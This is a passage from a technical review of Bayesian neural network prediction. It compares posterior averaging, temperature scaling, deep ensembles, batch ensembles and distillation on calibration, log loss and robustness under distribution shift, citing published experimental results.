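The difference of 0.0014 nats is reported without an interval, so it is best read as a tie. This is consistent with the large-sample formulas. With 20 weights and 500 examples, h is about 0.04, and averaging should save only about 0.0004 nats. The sampled networks also barely disagreed, with a mean KL divergence of 0.012 nats from the averaged prediction. The weight mean works as a plug-in here because the samples share a basin. Averaging weights across basins can produce a useless network, as the sign-flipped tanh pair showed.

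Zhumekenov and colleagues mainly studied a different way to spread weights around a solution. The method starts from a point estimate, draws an outcome from the network's predicted probabilities, takes a small gradient step toward that outcome, and repeats this many times with shrinking steps. Different random runs end at different weights, and the spread of those weights represents the uncertainty. They applied the method to a convolutional network with 47,154 weights on MNIST, starting every run from the same MAP estimate.

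| Predictor on MNIST | Log predictive density | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP plug-in | −0.038 | 0.001 | 98.8% |
| Average, plain steps | −0.038 | 0.001 | 98.8% |
| Average, steps scaled weight by weight, scales updated periodically | −0.094 | 0.058 | 98.6% |
| Average, steps scaled weight by weight, scales fixed | −0.991 | 0.605 | 98.4% |

With plain steps, the weights hardly moved, so averaging reproduced the plug-in with much more computation. The scaled versions spread out, and all scored worse than their own centre. In the last row, the variance of the weights was only about 0.00015, but that of the logits was 102. Zhumekenov and colleagues suspect that scaling each weight separately fails because it ignores the correlations between weights. In the linear theory, mean-field inference inflates its predictions for the same reason.

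Averaging within a basin helps more when there is little data relative to the number of weights. *Position* compares methods on the airfoil task with a network that has three hidden layers of 16 units, using ten processor cores and three random seeds. A single chain with 1,000 samples had a higher log predictive density than mean-field inference, a Laplace approximation or a deep ensemble of ten, and ten chains scored higher still. An ensemble needed 35 members to match the single chain, and took longer to run even with the work spread over the cores.

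This is the opposite of the ResNet-18 result, where eight separately trained networks clearly beat one chain. The airfoil data set has only 1,503 rows for roughly 700 weights, so d/n is about a half. At that ratio, the linear formulas predict a substantial loss from ignoring the uncertainty around each solution, as a deep ensemble does. The matched run times also exclude the time users spend on prediction, which takes 1,000 forward passes with the single chain and 35 with the ensemble.

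## Is the gain more than recalibration or extra computation?

Averaging adds computation to every prediction. An ordinary network can also be improved by correcting its confidence with one fitted number, which takes less computation, or by using the extra computation for a larger network. Many comparisons omit both alternatives. In the HMC experiments on CIFAR-10, for example, the single SGD network was badly overconfident, so output temperature scaling would probably have reduced its deficit in log score.

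### The two parts of the log loss

Sort the test inputs into groups that receive the same prediction. In one group, every input gets the class probabilities p, while the labels actually occur with frequencies c. The expected log loss in that group is

−Σₖ cₖ log pₖ = KL(c ‖ p) + H(c)

where H(c) = −Σₖ cₖ log cₖ is the entropy of the group's labels. The mean of the first term over all groups is the calibration error, which is zero if the stated probabilities match the frequencies. The mean of the second is the refinement error, which is low if the predictions separate the classes well. According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), DeGroot and Fienberg showed in 1983 that proper scoring rules in general split this way.

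In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) describe the refinement error as the lowest loss achievable by remapping the network's predictions to better probabilities, and the calibration error as the loss that this remapping would remove. Temperature scaling is a simple remapping that never merges two different predictions, so it doesn't change the refinement error. Because it has only one adjustable number, it usually can't correct every group at once.

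Suppose a two-class network is confident on half of its inputs, where it gives its predicted class 99% probability and is right 90% of the time. On the other half, it gives its predicted class 70% probability and is right 70% of the time. A second network has the same confidence and accuracy on each half. The two networks predict different classes on 10% of the confident inputs and 30% of the less confident ones. The table gives the losses in nats.

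| Prediction | Calibration error | Refinement error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.072 | 0.468 | 0.540 |
| One network, recalibrated (T = 1.9) | 0.010 | 0.468 | 0.478 |
| Average of two | 0.029 | 0.417 | 0.446 |
| Average of two, recalibrated (T = 1.4) | 0.018 | 0.417 | 0.435 |

Temperature scaling removes most, but not all, of the single network's calibration error, because the confident predictions need a temperature of 2.1 and the less confident ones need no change. Averaging improves both groups of predictions. When the confident networks disagree, each assigns 99% probability to its own answer, but the average is 50%, which is correct. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time, so their agreement provides information that neither network provides alone.

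The average's test log predictive density is 0.094 nats higher than the single solution's before recalibration and 0.043 nats higher after both are recalibrated. Omitting temperature scaling would therefore more than double the apparent benefit of averaging.

### How far temperature scaling goes

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues tested temperature scaling on 19 combinations of network and data set. Before scaling, most had an expected calibration error of 4% to 10%. Fitting a single temperature to minimize log loss on validation data lowered the error from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, and from 5.5% to 1.9% for a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet. It did not help on the Reuters news articles, where the error was already below 1%.

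More flexible corrections did no better than a single temperature on images. Fitting a separate factor for each class gave nearly equal factors, which made the correction equivalent to a single temperature. A full matrix of adjustments overfitted the validation set and raised the error on CIFAR-100 to 25.5%.

These percentages correspond to small amounts of log loss. With two outcomes, a small gap g between the stated probability p and the true frequency adds about g²/(2p(1 − p)) nats. At 80% confidence, a gap of 1.3 points adds about 0.0005 nats, while overconfidence by 16.5 points adds about 0.07. If the gaps that remain after scaling are all about as small as 1.3 points, averaging has almost no calibration error left to remove, and any substantial gain must come from refinement. But the ECE measures calibration only for the predicted class, so it can miss errors in how a network divides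 the remaining probability.

Guo and colleagues also found how the overconfidence arises. Late in training on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27%, but the test log loss got worse because the network's predictions became overconfident. Temperature scaling keeps the improvement in classification and undoes much of the overconfidence.

Berta and colleagues tracked a ResNet-18 during training on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration error and refinement error reach their minima at different times. Stopping at the lowest validation loss therefore minimizes neither. They instead apply temperature scaling after every epoch, select the network with the lowest validation loss after scaling, and recalibrate it. Across several architectures and types of data, this gave a lower test loss than the usual stopping rule. A fair single-network baseline should arguably include this procedure, since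 it needs no additional network.

How a network was trained also affects whether it needs recalibration. Berta and colleagues note that networks trained with a single pass over a very large data set are often well calibrated. Overconfidence is more common after many passes over the same data, and fine-tuning tends to bring it back.

### Comparing methods after recalibration

In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) recalibrated every predictor, including the single networks, before comparing log scores. For each of five random splits of the test set into halves, they fitted the temperature on one half and scored the other. They tested four kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

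Recalibration removed much of the apparent advantage of Bayesian methods that stay near one solution. With ten samples from a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, mean-field variational inference had a log loss of 0.127 and a KFAC Laplace approximation 0.122, against 0.125 for a single network. A deep ensemble of ten networks had a loss of 0.095. On VGG16, an older architecture, variational inference was still clearly better than the single network, at 0.184 against 0.223, but the ensemble was better still, at 0.148.

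Ashukha and colleagues measured each method by the number of independently trained networks an ensemble would need to match its recalibrated score. The table includes two methods that save several networks during one training run. Snapshot ensembles repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate and save the weights at each low point. Fast geometric ensembles do the same with much shorter cycles, starting from a trained network.

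| Method | Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, 100 samples | ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 50 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensemble | 20.0 | 4.2 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 18.8 | not tested |
| Fast geometric ensemble | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| SWAG | 6.0 | not tested |
| Mean-field variational inference | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.5 | not tested |
| KFAC Laplace | 1.1 | 1.0 |

A hundred samples from the Laplace approximation were worth barely more than one network. Methods that reach several basins did far better than those confined to one. These comparisons don't test the exact posterior, and some of the approximations were heavily tempered. For variational inference on the CIFAR datasets, the researchers multiplied most of the KL penalty by 0.0001 or less, which makes the approximate posterior extremely cold.

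Deep ensembles kept a large advantage after recalibration. On ImageNet, the log loss was 0.938 for one ResNet-50, 0.823 for five, 0.805 for ten and 0.788 for fifty. The error rate also fell, from 23.9% for one network to 21.2% for five. Temperature scaling can't change which class has the highest probability, so at least that part of the improvement can't come from recalibration.

### Averages need recalibrating too

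The softening effect of averaging can be measured exactly for a two-class problem. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, define a score that compares a classifier's actual squared error with the error implied by its own probabilities:

DC(p) = E[(Y − p)² − p(1 − p)]

Here Y is 1 or 0, and p is the predicted probability of 1. The score is zero for a calibrated classifier, positive for a typical overconfident one and negative for a typical underconfident one. For two equally weighted networks,

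DC(average) = mean DC of the two − ½ E[(p₁ − p₂)²]

Averaging always lowers the score, and by more when the networks disagree more. So if the networks are calibrated but differ at all, their average is miscalibrated.

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, reach a similar conclusion for any number of classes. An ensemble's confidence in its chosen class can't exceed the members' average confidence in theirs. So if each member's mean confidence equals its accuracy, the ensemble's mean confidence is at most the members' average accuracy. If the ensemble is more accurate than that, which is the usual reason for building one, it is underconfident.

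Rahaman and Thiery measured the effect with ResNets trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images.

| Predictor | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Single network, recalibrated | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Ensemble | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Ensemble of separately recalibrated networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
| Ensemble, recalibrated after averaging | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

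Before recalibration, the ensemble's test log predictive density is 0.39 nats higher than the single network's. After both are recalibrated, the difference is 0.30 nats, so about three quarters of the gain remains in this case. Recalibrating each member before averaging made the ensemble worse, because the members' overconfidence had been offsetting the softening from averaging. Using a single temperature for all members avoids this because it leaves each of them slightly overconfident.

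Averaging hurts calibration most when the members are already underconfident. This often happens with mixup, a data augmentation method that trains on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and strong mixup, averaging fifteen networks instead of using one raised the ECE from 7.3% to 13.9%. Recalibrating the average lowered it to 3.2%. With mixup on the full CIFAR-100 set, averaging also raised the ECE, from 3.3% to 5.5% for SWAG and from 4.9% to 9.1% for Monte Carlo dropout.

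In Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, the best output temperature for the ensemble was always below 1. They suspect that a related mechanism causes the cold posterior effect, since cooling the posterior also makes the average more confident. This added confidence could explain some of the improvement in log score and calibration. But in Wenzel and colleagues' experiments, cooling also raised the accuracy of the ResNet average, and sharpening the output of a fixed average cannot raise its accuracy.

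How the temperature is chosen matters. Wu and Gales chose theirs to minimise the ECE, using ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-100. For one DenseNet, recalibrating the average lowered the ECE from 2.5% to 1.8% but raised the log loss from 0.670 to 0.685. For a wide ResNet both measures improved, with the log loss falling from 0.623 to 0.612. A single temperature still left some calibration error, but using six, one for each range of confidence, lowered the wide ResNet's log loss by only about another 0.002 nats, to 0.610.

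### One larger network instead of several

A recalibrated ensemble still uses several times as much computation as the single network it beats. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for larger single networks that score as well as an ensemble, and asked whether the ensemble offers anything those networks lack.

In one comparison on CIFAR-10, an ensemble of four ResNet-18s and a single WideResNet-18-4 both had Brier scores of about 0.084 on the standard test set and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images collected in the same way. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, so lower is better. The ensemble and the larger network also improved on a single ResNet-18 for much the same images, and their per-image gains had a correlation of 0.81 on the standard test set and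 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. The gains of two equally good ensembles, or two equally good single networks, would be expected to agree about as closely.

For the Brier score, the gain from averaging on each image exactly equals the variance of the members' predictions. In this experiment, that variance mostly identified the images on which a larger network would do better. Many researchers instead read it as a measure of what the model doesn't know, which a single network supposedly can't express.

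Abe and colleagues then tested robustness with 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet. A single network's performance on the standard test set largely predicts its performance on a shifted one, such as CINIC-10, which has the same classes as CIFAR-10 but many images from another source. Ensembles of four networks followed the same trend in accuracy, log loss and Brier score, so they were no more robust than single networks that scored equally well on the standard test set. The researchers don't mention temperature scaling for the ensembles or the single networks, so a comparison after recalibration might give a different result.

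They still describe ensembling as a reliable way to improve any given network, and note that training one network to match an ensemble is not always easy. Their larger networks match the ensembles' performance, but this doesn't show that the larger networks need less computation. The match also covers only predictions of one label at a time. A plug-in network of any size treats several labels as independent, so it can't reproduce the advantage in joint prediction that Osband and colleagues measured.

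### More diverse members or stronger ones

An ensemble's log loss equals its members' mean log loss minus the gap from Jensen's inequality, which grows as their predictions spread apart. Training the members to disagree can therefore improve the ensemble by widening this gap, but more disagreement usually makes the members themselves worse.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained nearly 600 ensembles with objectives that reward or penalise disagreement. Rewarding disagreement improved ensembles of small networks, such as ResNet-8, but consistently harmed ensembles of larger ones, such as ResNet-18. Penalising it in the large networks did little damage and sometimes helped.

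They trace the harm to predictions that are already confident and correct, which make up most of a large network's predictions. Suppose two networks both give the true label a probability of 0.99. The networks have little room to disagree unless one gets worse. If one drops to 0.80, their mean loss rises from 0.010 to 0.117 nats. Disagreement reduces the ensemble's loss by only 0.006 relative to that mean, leaving it at 0.111.

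One of the objectives rewards variance in the probabilities that members give to the true label, much like Masegosa's second-order bound. Masegosa found that rewarding disagreement helped ensembles of networks with 20 hidden units. The two sets of results are compatible if the benefit depends on network size, and they suggest that Masegosa's gains would not carry over to a ResNet-18. Abe and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Jeffares and colleagues, who showed that one objective for training members jointly can reach degenerate solutions even in regression or with small networks.

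Ensemble members can also disagree more without being individually worse, for example when they have different architectures. Abe and colleagues formed more than 1,000 ensembles from 304 separately trained networks and found that mixing architectures did slightly better than using a single architecture. Choosing stronger networks helped far more, even though stronger networks disagree less. These results apply to ensembles that average probabilities. The study did not examine diversity in the members' weights or internal features, so it does not rule out gains from such diversity.

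### Splitting a fixed budget

Doubling the width of every hidden layer roughly quadruples the number of weights and the computation, because each layer's weights form a matrix. A fixed budget therefore allows, say, four networks of ordinary width or one that is twice as wide. According to Abe and colleagues, earlier studies found that the two options often perform similarly. In one of those studies, Kondratyuk and colleagues (2020) argue in their title that ensembling smaller models can be more efficient than using a single large one. So neither option is always better, and the choice probably depends on how much the network still gains from extra size.

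On ImageNet, ensembles had strongly diminishing returns. Going from one ResNet-50 to five gained 0.115 nats after recalibration, about three quarters of the gain from fifty. Going from ten to fifty gained only 0.017. Someone with enough compute for fifty copies would therefore probably do better with a few much larger networks, unless extra size had also stopped helping.

A single network can also use extra forward passes without further training. In test-time augmentation, it classifies several random crops of the same image and averages the probabilities. Ashukha and colleagues compared test-time augmentation with deep ensembles using the same number of forward passes. The table gives the ResNet-50's log loss on ImageNet after recalibration, with one pass per crop or network.

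| Forward passes | One network, random crops | Ensemble, same central crop | Ensemble, one random crop per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.900 | 0.823 | 0.855 |
| 10 | 0.851 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| 50 | 0.805 | 0.788 | 0.739 |

With fifty crops, one network did as well as ten networks that were all given the central crop. The ordinary ensemble's lead shrank from 0.077 nats to 0.017 when both methods used the same number of passes. But giving each ensemble member its own random crop restored a lead of 0.066 nats at fifty passes, so averaging over networks adds a gain beyond that of averaging over crops. The ensemble also took fifty times as much training.

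This experiment also shows why recalibration has to come before the comparison, since the raw log score would have ranked the better predictor lower. Random crops made the ImageNet ensembles more accurate but left their predictions badly calibrated, which lowered their log score until the researchers fitted a temperature.

The result changes again if training takes most of the computation. On the CIFAR sets, methods that save several networks from one run usually matched a deep ensemble while training for two to five times fewer epochs. They needed many more networks, so prediction took up to 25 times as much computation. More recent work doesn't always give the methods equal computation. In the 2026 ResNet-18 comparison by Sommer and colleagues, sampling used more than the deep ensemble for both training and prediction.

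Some methods let the members share most of their weights. In a batch ensemble, each member's weight matrix is a shared matrix multiplied, entry by entry, by rᵢsᵢ′, where rᵢ and sᵢ are that member's own vectors. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 shared weights, and each member adds 1,024. Four members therefore increase the layer's storage by 1.6%, whereas four separate copies would increase it by 300%. Each image still has to pass through the layer once per member, but the computer can process these passes together.

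Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles*, compared a single network, a deep ensemble and three ensembles that need less computation on synthetic images of 17 kinds of industrial part. The batch ensemble matched the deep ensemble in accuracy and in the quality of its uncertainty estimates, and used considerably less training time, prediction time and memory. Snapshot ensembles did less well, as did a method that trains several subnetworks inside one network. Thuy and Benoit mainly tested whether the models flag unfamiliar parts, so their results provide little evidence on whether the batch ensemble would beat a recalibrated single network in log score.

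### Distilling the average into one network

Distillation tries to keep the benefit of averaging without paying for it at every prediction. After training the ensemble, one trains a single student network to reproduce its averaged probabilities. For each input the student minimises

−Σₖ p̄ₖ log sₖ

where p̄ₖ is the average probability of class k and sₖ is the student's. This equals KL(p̄ ‖ s) plus a term that does not depend on the student.

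When predicting one label at a time, a student can in principle keep the whole gain, because a large enough network can represent the average's mapping from inputs to probabilities. If the average's probabilities p̄ are correct, a student with probabilities s has an expected log loss that is higher by exactly the mean of KL(p̄ ‖ s). Under that assumption, a student with a mean divergence of 0.02 nats from the five-network ImageNet ensemble would keep about 83% of that ensemble's 0.115-nat gain. Ashukha and colleagues tested only full ensembles, so their results don't show how close real students come.

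How much the student learns from distillation depends on the inputs. Large networks hardly disagree on the training images, so the student learns little more from their average than from the labels. On a new image, where two ensemble members might give a class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the student would learn to predict 0.5. Unlabelled images are therefore useful for distillation, because the ensemble supplies the targets.

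An ordinary student also learns only the average and not which members disagreed. In regression, a student that outputs one Gaussian can match the mean and variance of the mixture but can't reproduce several separate peaks. Like any other plug-in, the student loses the advantage in joint prediction. In 2020 Tran and colleagues proposed Hydra, a method meant to preserve the ensemble's diversity in the distilled model.

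## What happens when test inputs differ from the training data?

In the comparisons so far, the test inputs came from the same source as the training inputs. In practice they often don't, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. Researchers call this distribution shift. It is called covariate shift if only the inputs change and the correct label probabilities for each input stay the same.

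In theory, averaging should help more under covariate shift. Aitchison's 1975 theorem applies at any test input, so if the model and prior are correct, the posterior predictive has the best expected score at unfamiliar inputs too. Its advantage over the plug-in is also larger there, because h grows with distance from the training data. The sampled networks make similar predictions where the data constrain them and can make different ones elsewhere, so their average becomes less confident as the networks become less reliable. But the prior also has more influence on predictions far from the training data, so a wrong prior does the most damage there.

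### Confidence far from the data

Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so these networks are piecewise linear. When an input x is multiplied by a growing factor δ, the point δx eventually stays within one linear region, where the gaps between the logits grow linearly with δ. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that a single trained network's confidence then approaches 1 for almost every x, provided no two classes have identical slopes in any region. Output temperature scaling only delays this, because it divides the growing logits by a constant.

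Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that a Gaussian distribution over the weights limits the confidence of a two-class network. They used MacKay's moderated output, sigmoid(m/√(1 + πv/8)). Far from the data the logit m grows like δ, but its standard deviation √v does too, so the ratio levels off. A Gaussian over the last layer alone is enough. If μ is the vector of mean last-layer weights and s² is the smallest variance of those weights in any direction, the limiting confidence is at most

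sigmoid(‖μ‖ / √(πs²/8))

Suppose the logit is wδ, where w has mean 2 and standard deviation 1. At δ = 1, the plug-in probability is 0.88 and the moderated probability is 0.84. At δ = 10, the plug-in probability is within a few billionths of 1, while the moderated probability is 0.96 and has almost stopped rising. The exact average approaches 0.977 as δ grows, because 97.7% of the sampled weights are positive and the rest give the other class a probability near 1.

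The bound can be too weak to be useful. With a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 1, the limit is 0.9999999. A posterior narrowed by plenty of data can therefore still give almost certain predictions far from that data.

Kristiadi and colleagues trained networks to separate the two CIFAR-10 classes hardest to tell apart, then tested them on noise images with pixel values multiplied by 100. Mean confidence was 98.9% for the plug-in, 97.6% after temperature scaling and 50.6% for a last-layer Laplace approximation. The last-layer method was less reliable with ten classes, which the theorem doesn't cover. On greatly magnified noise, the version trained on MNIST was still 99.9% confident, while a KFAC approximation over all layers was 56% confident.

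The comparison favoured the Laplace methods because Kristiadi and colleagues tuned the prior variance partly to produce low confidence on noise images, but fitted the output temperature only to ordinary images. The last-layer Laplace method lowered confidence far from the training data, but it also lowered the two-class CIFAR network's mean confidence on ordinary test images from 96.3% to 76.4%.

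### Corrupted images and later benchmarks

Real shifts are usually milder than magnified noise. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, each at five intensities. The corrupted CIFAR-10 test set is called CIFAR-10-C.

Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the corruption increased. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, gave a low calibration error under mild corruption but a much higher one under severe corruption. It still improved on no correction, but Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of ten networks tended to do better, and the ensembles were best overall. On advertising data, where the researchers replaced categories at random to imitate a shift, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no correction.

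Temperature scaling can correct a network's confidence on clean images but leave it overconfident on corrupted ones. Suppose it lowers a two-class network's confidence from 97% to 90%, which matches the network's accuracy on clean images. On corrupted images, the network's confidence is still 90%, but it is right only 65% of the time. Its log loss there is 0.87 nats, worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 50:50. If a second such network makes independent errors, averaging the two networks' predictions gives a log loss of 0.64, because the average is 50:50 whenever they disagree. This adjustment requires no labelled corrupted images. Real networks make correlated errors, so averaging helps them less.

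Ovadia and colleagues also found that mean-field variational inference was the most robust method on MNIST, but they struggled to make it work on larger problems. Applying variational inference or dropout to only the last layer gave worse results than the plain network on the shifted image sets, so bounding confidence infinitely far from the training data doesn't guarantee good predictions on moderately altered images.

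Later benchmarks confirm that deep ensembles perform best. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10-C at the highest corruption intensity. A single network was right 55.8% of the time, but it was so overconfident that its log predictive density was −2.55, below the −2.30 of uniform guessing. Deep ensembles had the best accuracy and calibration, and dropout also improved on the single network. The batch ensemble, whose members share most of their weights, behaved more like a single network than an ensemble. This weakens the case for using it as a substitute that needs less computation, despite the favourable results on industrial parts described earlier.

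As described earlier, Abe and colleagues found ensembles no more robust than single networks that score equally well on clean data, which changes the explanation for the ensembles' success. Ovadia and colleagues had doubled the number of filters in their single networks without improving robustness, but those wider networks may not have matched the ensemble on clean images. Abe and colleagues also found that ensemble members disagree more on shifted images, but only because each member is less certain there. When members were equally uncertain, they disagreed by nearly the same amount on familiar and shifted images. In a separate test, exact Bayesian inference produced extra disagreement on shifted inputs, so a deep ensemble seems to lack this property of the posterior.

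Temperature scaling compares better with the other methods on natural shifts than it did in the corruption experiments. *Laplace Redux* (2021) used five data sets from WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts that includes tumour images from different hospitals. The Laplace approximation was much better calibrated than the MAP plug-in and competitive with temperature scaling and ensembles. All three are therefore reasonable choices for these shifts, and temperature scaling needs the least computation.

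*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, October 2026) compared nine approximate methods with a MAP network at recognising sleep stages in rodents. The networks were trained on 169 day-long recordings of ordinary mice and tested on recordings from the same source and from five other groups, which included narcoleptic mice, animals from other laboratories and rats. Averaging generally improved accuracy and calibration on the five shifted groups but gave only modest gains on recordings from the training source. Methods that average over several basins did best. Four of the shifted groups had only four to eight recordings each, so small differences between methods on those groups are weak evidence that one method is better.

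According to Sørensen and colleagues, *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) likewise found that averaging over several basins often helps under realistic shifts, though the gains depend on the task and architecture. They also cite Jordahn and colleagues (2025), who found that adding local posterior spread around each ensemble member could improve predictions on shifted data but worsen them on data similar to the training data.

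### The most accurate posterior was the least robust

Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC had the best log score on clean CIFAR-10 images but was the least robust method they tested on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C. At high corruption intensities, its average over 720 sampled networks had lower accuracy and log predictive density than one SGD solution, while the results for calibration error were mixed. SGLD, a much cruder sampler, was the most robust on average. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if averaging helps because it approximates the posterior predictive, since a better approximation should then be more robust.

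The same effect appeared with a small network on MNIST digits when Gaussian noise was added to the test images. At a noise standard deviation of 3, SGD still classified nearly 60% of the images correctly, while a typical HMC sample classified only about 20% correctly. Averaging more than makes up for the weakness of individual samples on clean images, but it could not close this much larger gap.

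A follow-up, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), extended the tests to other shifts and small convolutional networks. When networks trained on MNIST were tested on photographed house numbers, the HMC averages were almost 20 percentage points less accurate than a MAP network. On some brightness and fog corruptions, one HMC average was no more accurate than guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90%. However, HMC remained competitive on rotated and sheared digits, and on a shift between two photograph collections it beat the MAP network, though not the ensemble.

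### A pixel that is always dark

The follow-up traces much of the failure to weights that the training data don't constrain. The border pixels of MNIST digits are always black, with value zero. In a fully connected network, each weight on such a pixel gets multiplied by zero for every training image and so has no effect on the likelihood. If w₀ is this weight and w₁ stands for all the others, with independent priors, the posterior is

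p(w₀, w₁ | D) ∝ p(w₀) · p(w₁) p(D | w₁)

The posterior for w₀ is therefore exactly its prior, however many digits the network is trained on. The MAP estimate sets w₀ to zero, where a Gaussian prior peaks.

Suppose each weight has an N(0, 1) prior, and a corruption raises 100 border pixels from 0 to 0.3. In a sampled network, this adds a random number with variance 100 × 0.3² = 9, or a standard deviation of 3, to the input of each hidden unit. It adds nothing in the MAP network, so that network's prediction doesn't change.

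Averaging over samples doesn't cancel the disturbance, because the units are not linear. For example, a ReLU unit outputs zero if its input from the rest of the image is −1. After the corruption, its input is distributed as N(−1, 9), and its mean output is 0.76. Later layers then receive signals from units that should be off, along with noise that varies between sampled networks. In a linear regression, by contrast, the average prediction would still equal the MAP prediction, and only the predictive variance would grow.

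The same argument applies whenever the training inputs do not vary in some direction, such as when two pixels always have equal values. In a convolutional network, the relevant inputs are the small image patches that the first layer processes. Noise tends to break such regularities, while rotation and shearing mostly preserve them, which fits the pattern of failures. Izmailov and colleagues tested this explanation by adding noise to MNIST images. The noise badly hurt the HMC average but not the MAP network when added along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. It affected both about equally when added along the 50 directions in which they varied most.

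This also explains why rougher approximations can be more robust to shifted inputs. A deep ensemble averages MAP solutions, and weight decay has driven the unconstrained weights to zero in every member. Without weight decay, these weights would keep their random starting values and could harm predictions in the same way. SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout also stay close to ordinary training. The robustness of these methods is therefore poor evidence that they approximate the posterior well.

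This is consistent with Aitchison's theorem because the prior is wrong, in a way that can't be detected from the training set. The border carries no information about the digit, but an N(0, 1) prior on every weight treats border pixels as no less relevant than central ones. If they were that relevant, a large change in the border should make predictions uncertain.

### A prior that follows the inputs

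The proposed repair, called the EmpCov prior, changes the prior for the first-layer weights of each hidden unit to

N(0, αΣ + εI)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive constant. The prior on the weights is wide in directions where the inputs vary and narrow where they don't. The weight on a pixel that is always dark has prior variance ε. Setting ε = 0.0001 reduces the standard deviation of the disturbance in the example from 3 to 0.03. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels. For convolutional networks, it uses the covariance of image patches instead.

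With the EmpCov prior, HMC became competitive with deep ensembles for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10. The improvement was greatest on noisy images and images from other datasets. Heavier-tailed priors had not solved the problem. But EmpCov alone helped little for the convolutional network on MNIST, which also needed a prior limiting the sum of the weights. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the HMC average still did worse than the MAP network. EmpCov also doesn't change the prior on later layers, where the training data don't constrain weights attached to units that never activate during training.

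This prior treats features absent from the training data as irrelevant. That is correct for border noise, but the network would also largely ignore a new feature that should lower its confidence in its prediction.

### Different temperatures for familiar and shifted inputs

A colder posterior could also reduce the disturbance, because it shrinks the spread of the unconstrained weights. In the first MNIST noise test, HMC at T = 0.001 was about as robust as SGD. In the follow-up, T = 0.01 improved predictions under some kinds of noise but worsened them on brightened and striped digits, and did not improve them significantly on average.

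For mean-field inference, a warm posterior may suit shifted inputs better. In the earlier example with two weights, matching the exact posterior variance takes T = 0.52 at familiar inputs such as (1, 1) but T = 11 at (1, −1), where mean-field inference understates the variance, so no single temperature corrects both. The required warming depends on the dimension. With 1,024 weights, the mean-field variance in a typical direction orthogonal to the data is already close to the exact value, so T ≈ 1 is correct for that direction.

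Odgers and colleagues found a similar pattern in regressions with fixed nonlinear features. The best-matching temperature was below 1 on familiar test data, but it was always higher on shifted data and often above 1. Choosing the temperature on familiar validation data can therefore make a mean-field network more overconfident after a shift.

These results differ from the HMC noise test, where cooling helped on shifted images, because Odgers and colleagues had a different target. They looked for the temperature that brings an approximation closest to the exact posterior, assuming that the prior is correct. In the HMC test, the sampler was already close to the exact posterior, and cooling helped because that posterior predicted badly. In a neural network with an unsuitable prior, a warm mean-field posterior could also predict badly for the same reason.

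### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some inputs have no correct label. If a network for classifying animals and vehicles receives a photograph of a house number, its log score is undefined, and the useful response is to flag the image. A simple detector flags images on which the network's confidence is low. Researchers usually measure its quality by the AUROC, the probability that a random familiar image gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the images, so a badly calibrated network can be an excellent detector.

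Kristiadi and colleagues tested ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with house numbers from the SVHN collection.

| Prediction | Mean confidence, CIFAR-10 | Mean confidence, SVHN | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP plug-in | 97.1% | 62.5% | 0.958 |
| MAP with temperature scaling | 95.4% | 54.6% | 0.961 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 92.8% | 45.9% | 0.964 |
| KFAC Laplace, all layers | 86.5% | 43.0% | 0.948 |

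The KFAC average had the lowest confidence on house numbers but was also the worst at distinguishing them from images like the training data, because its confidence fell on those images too. The last-layer average lowered confidence on house numbers by 17 percentage points but raised the AUROC by only 0.006.

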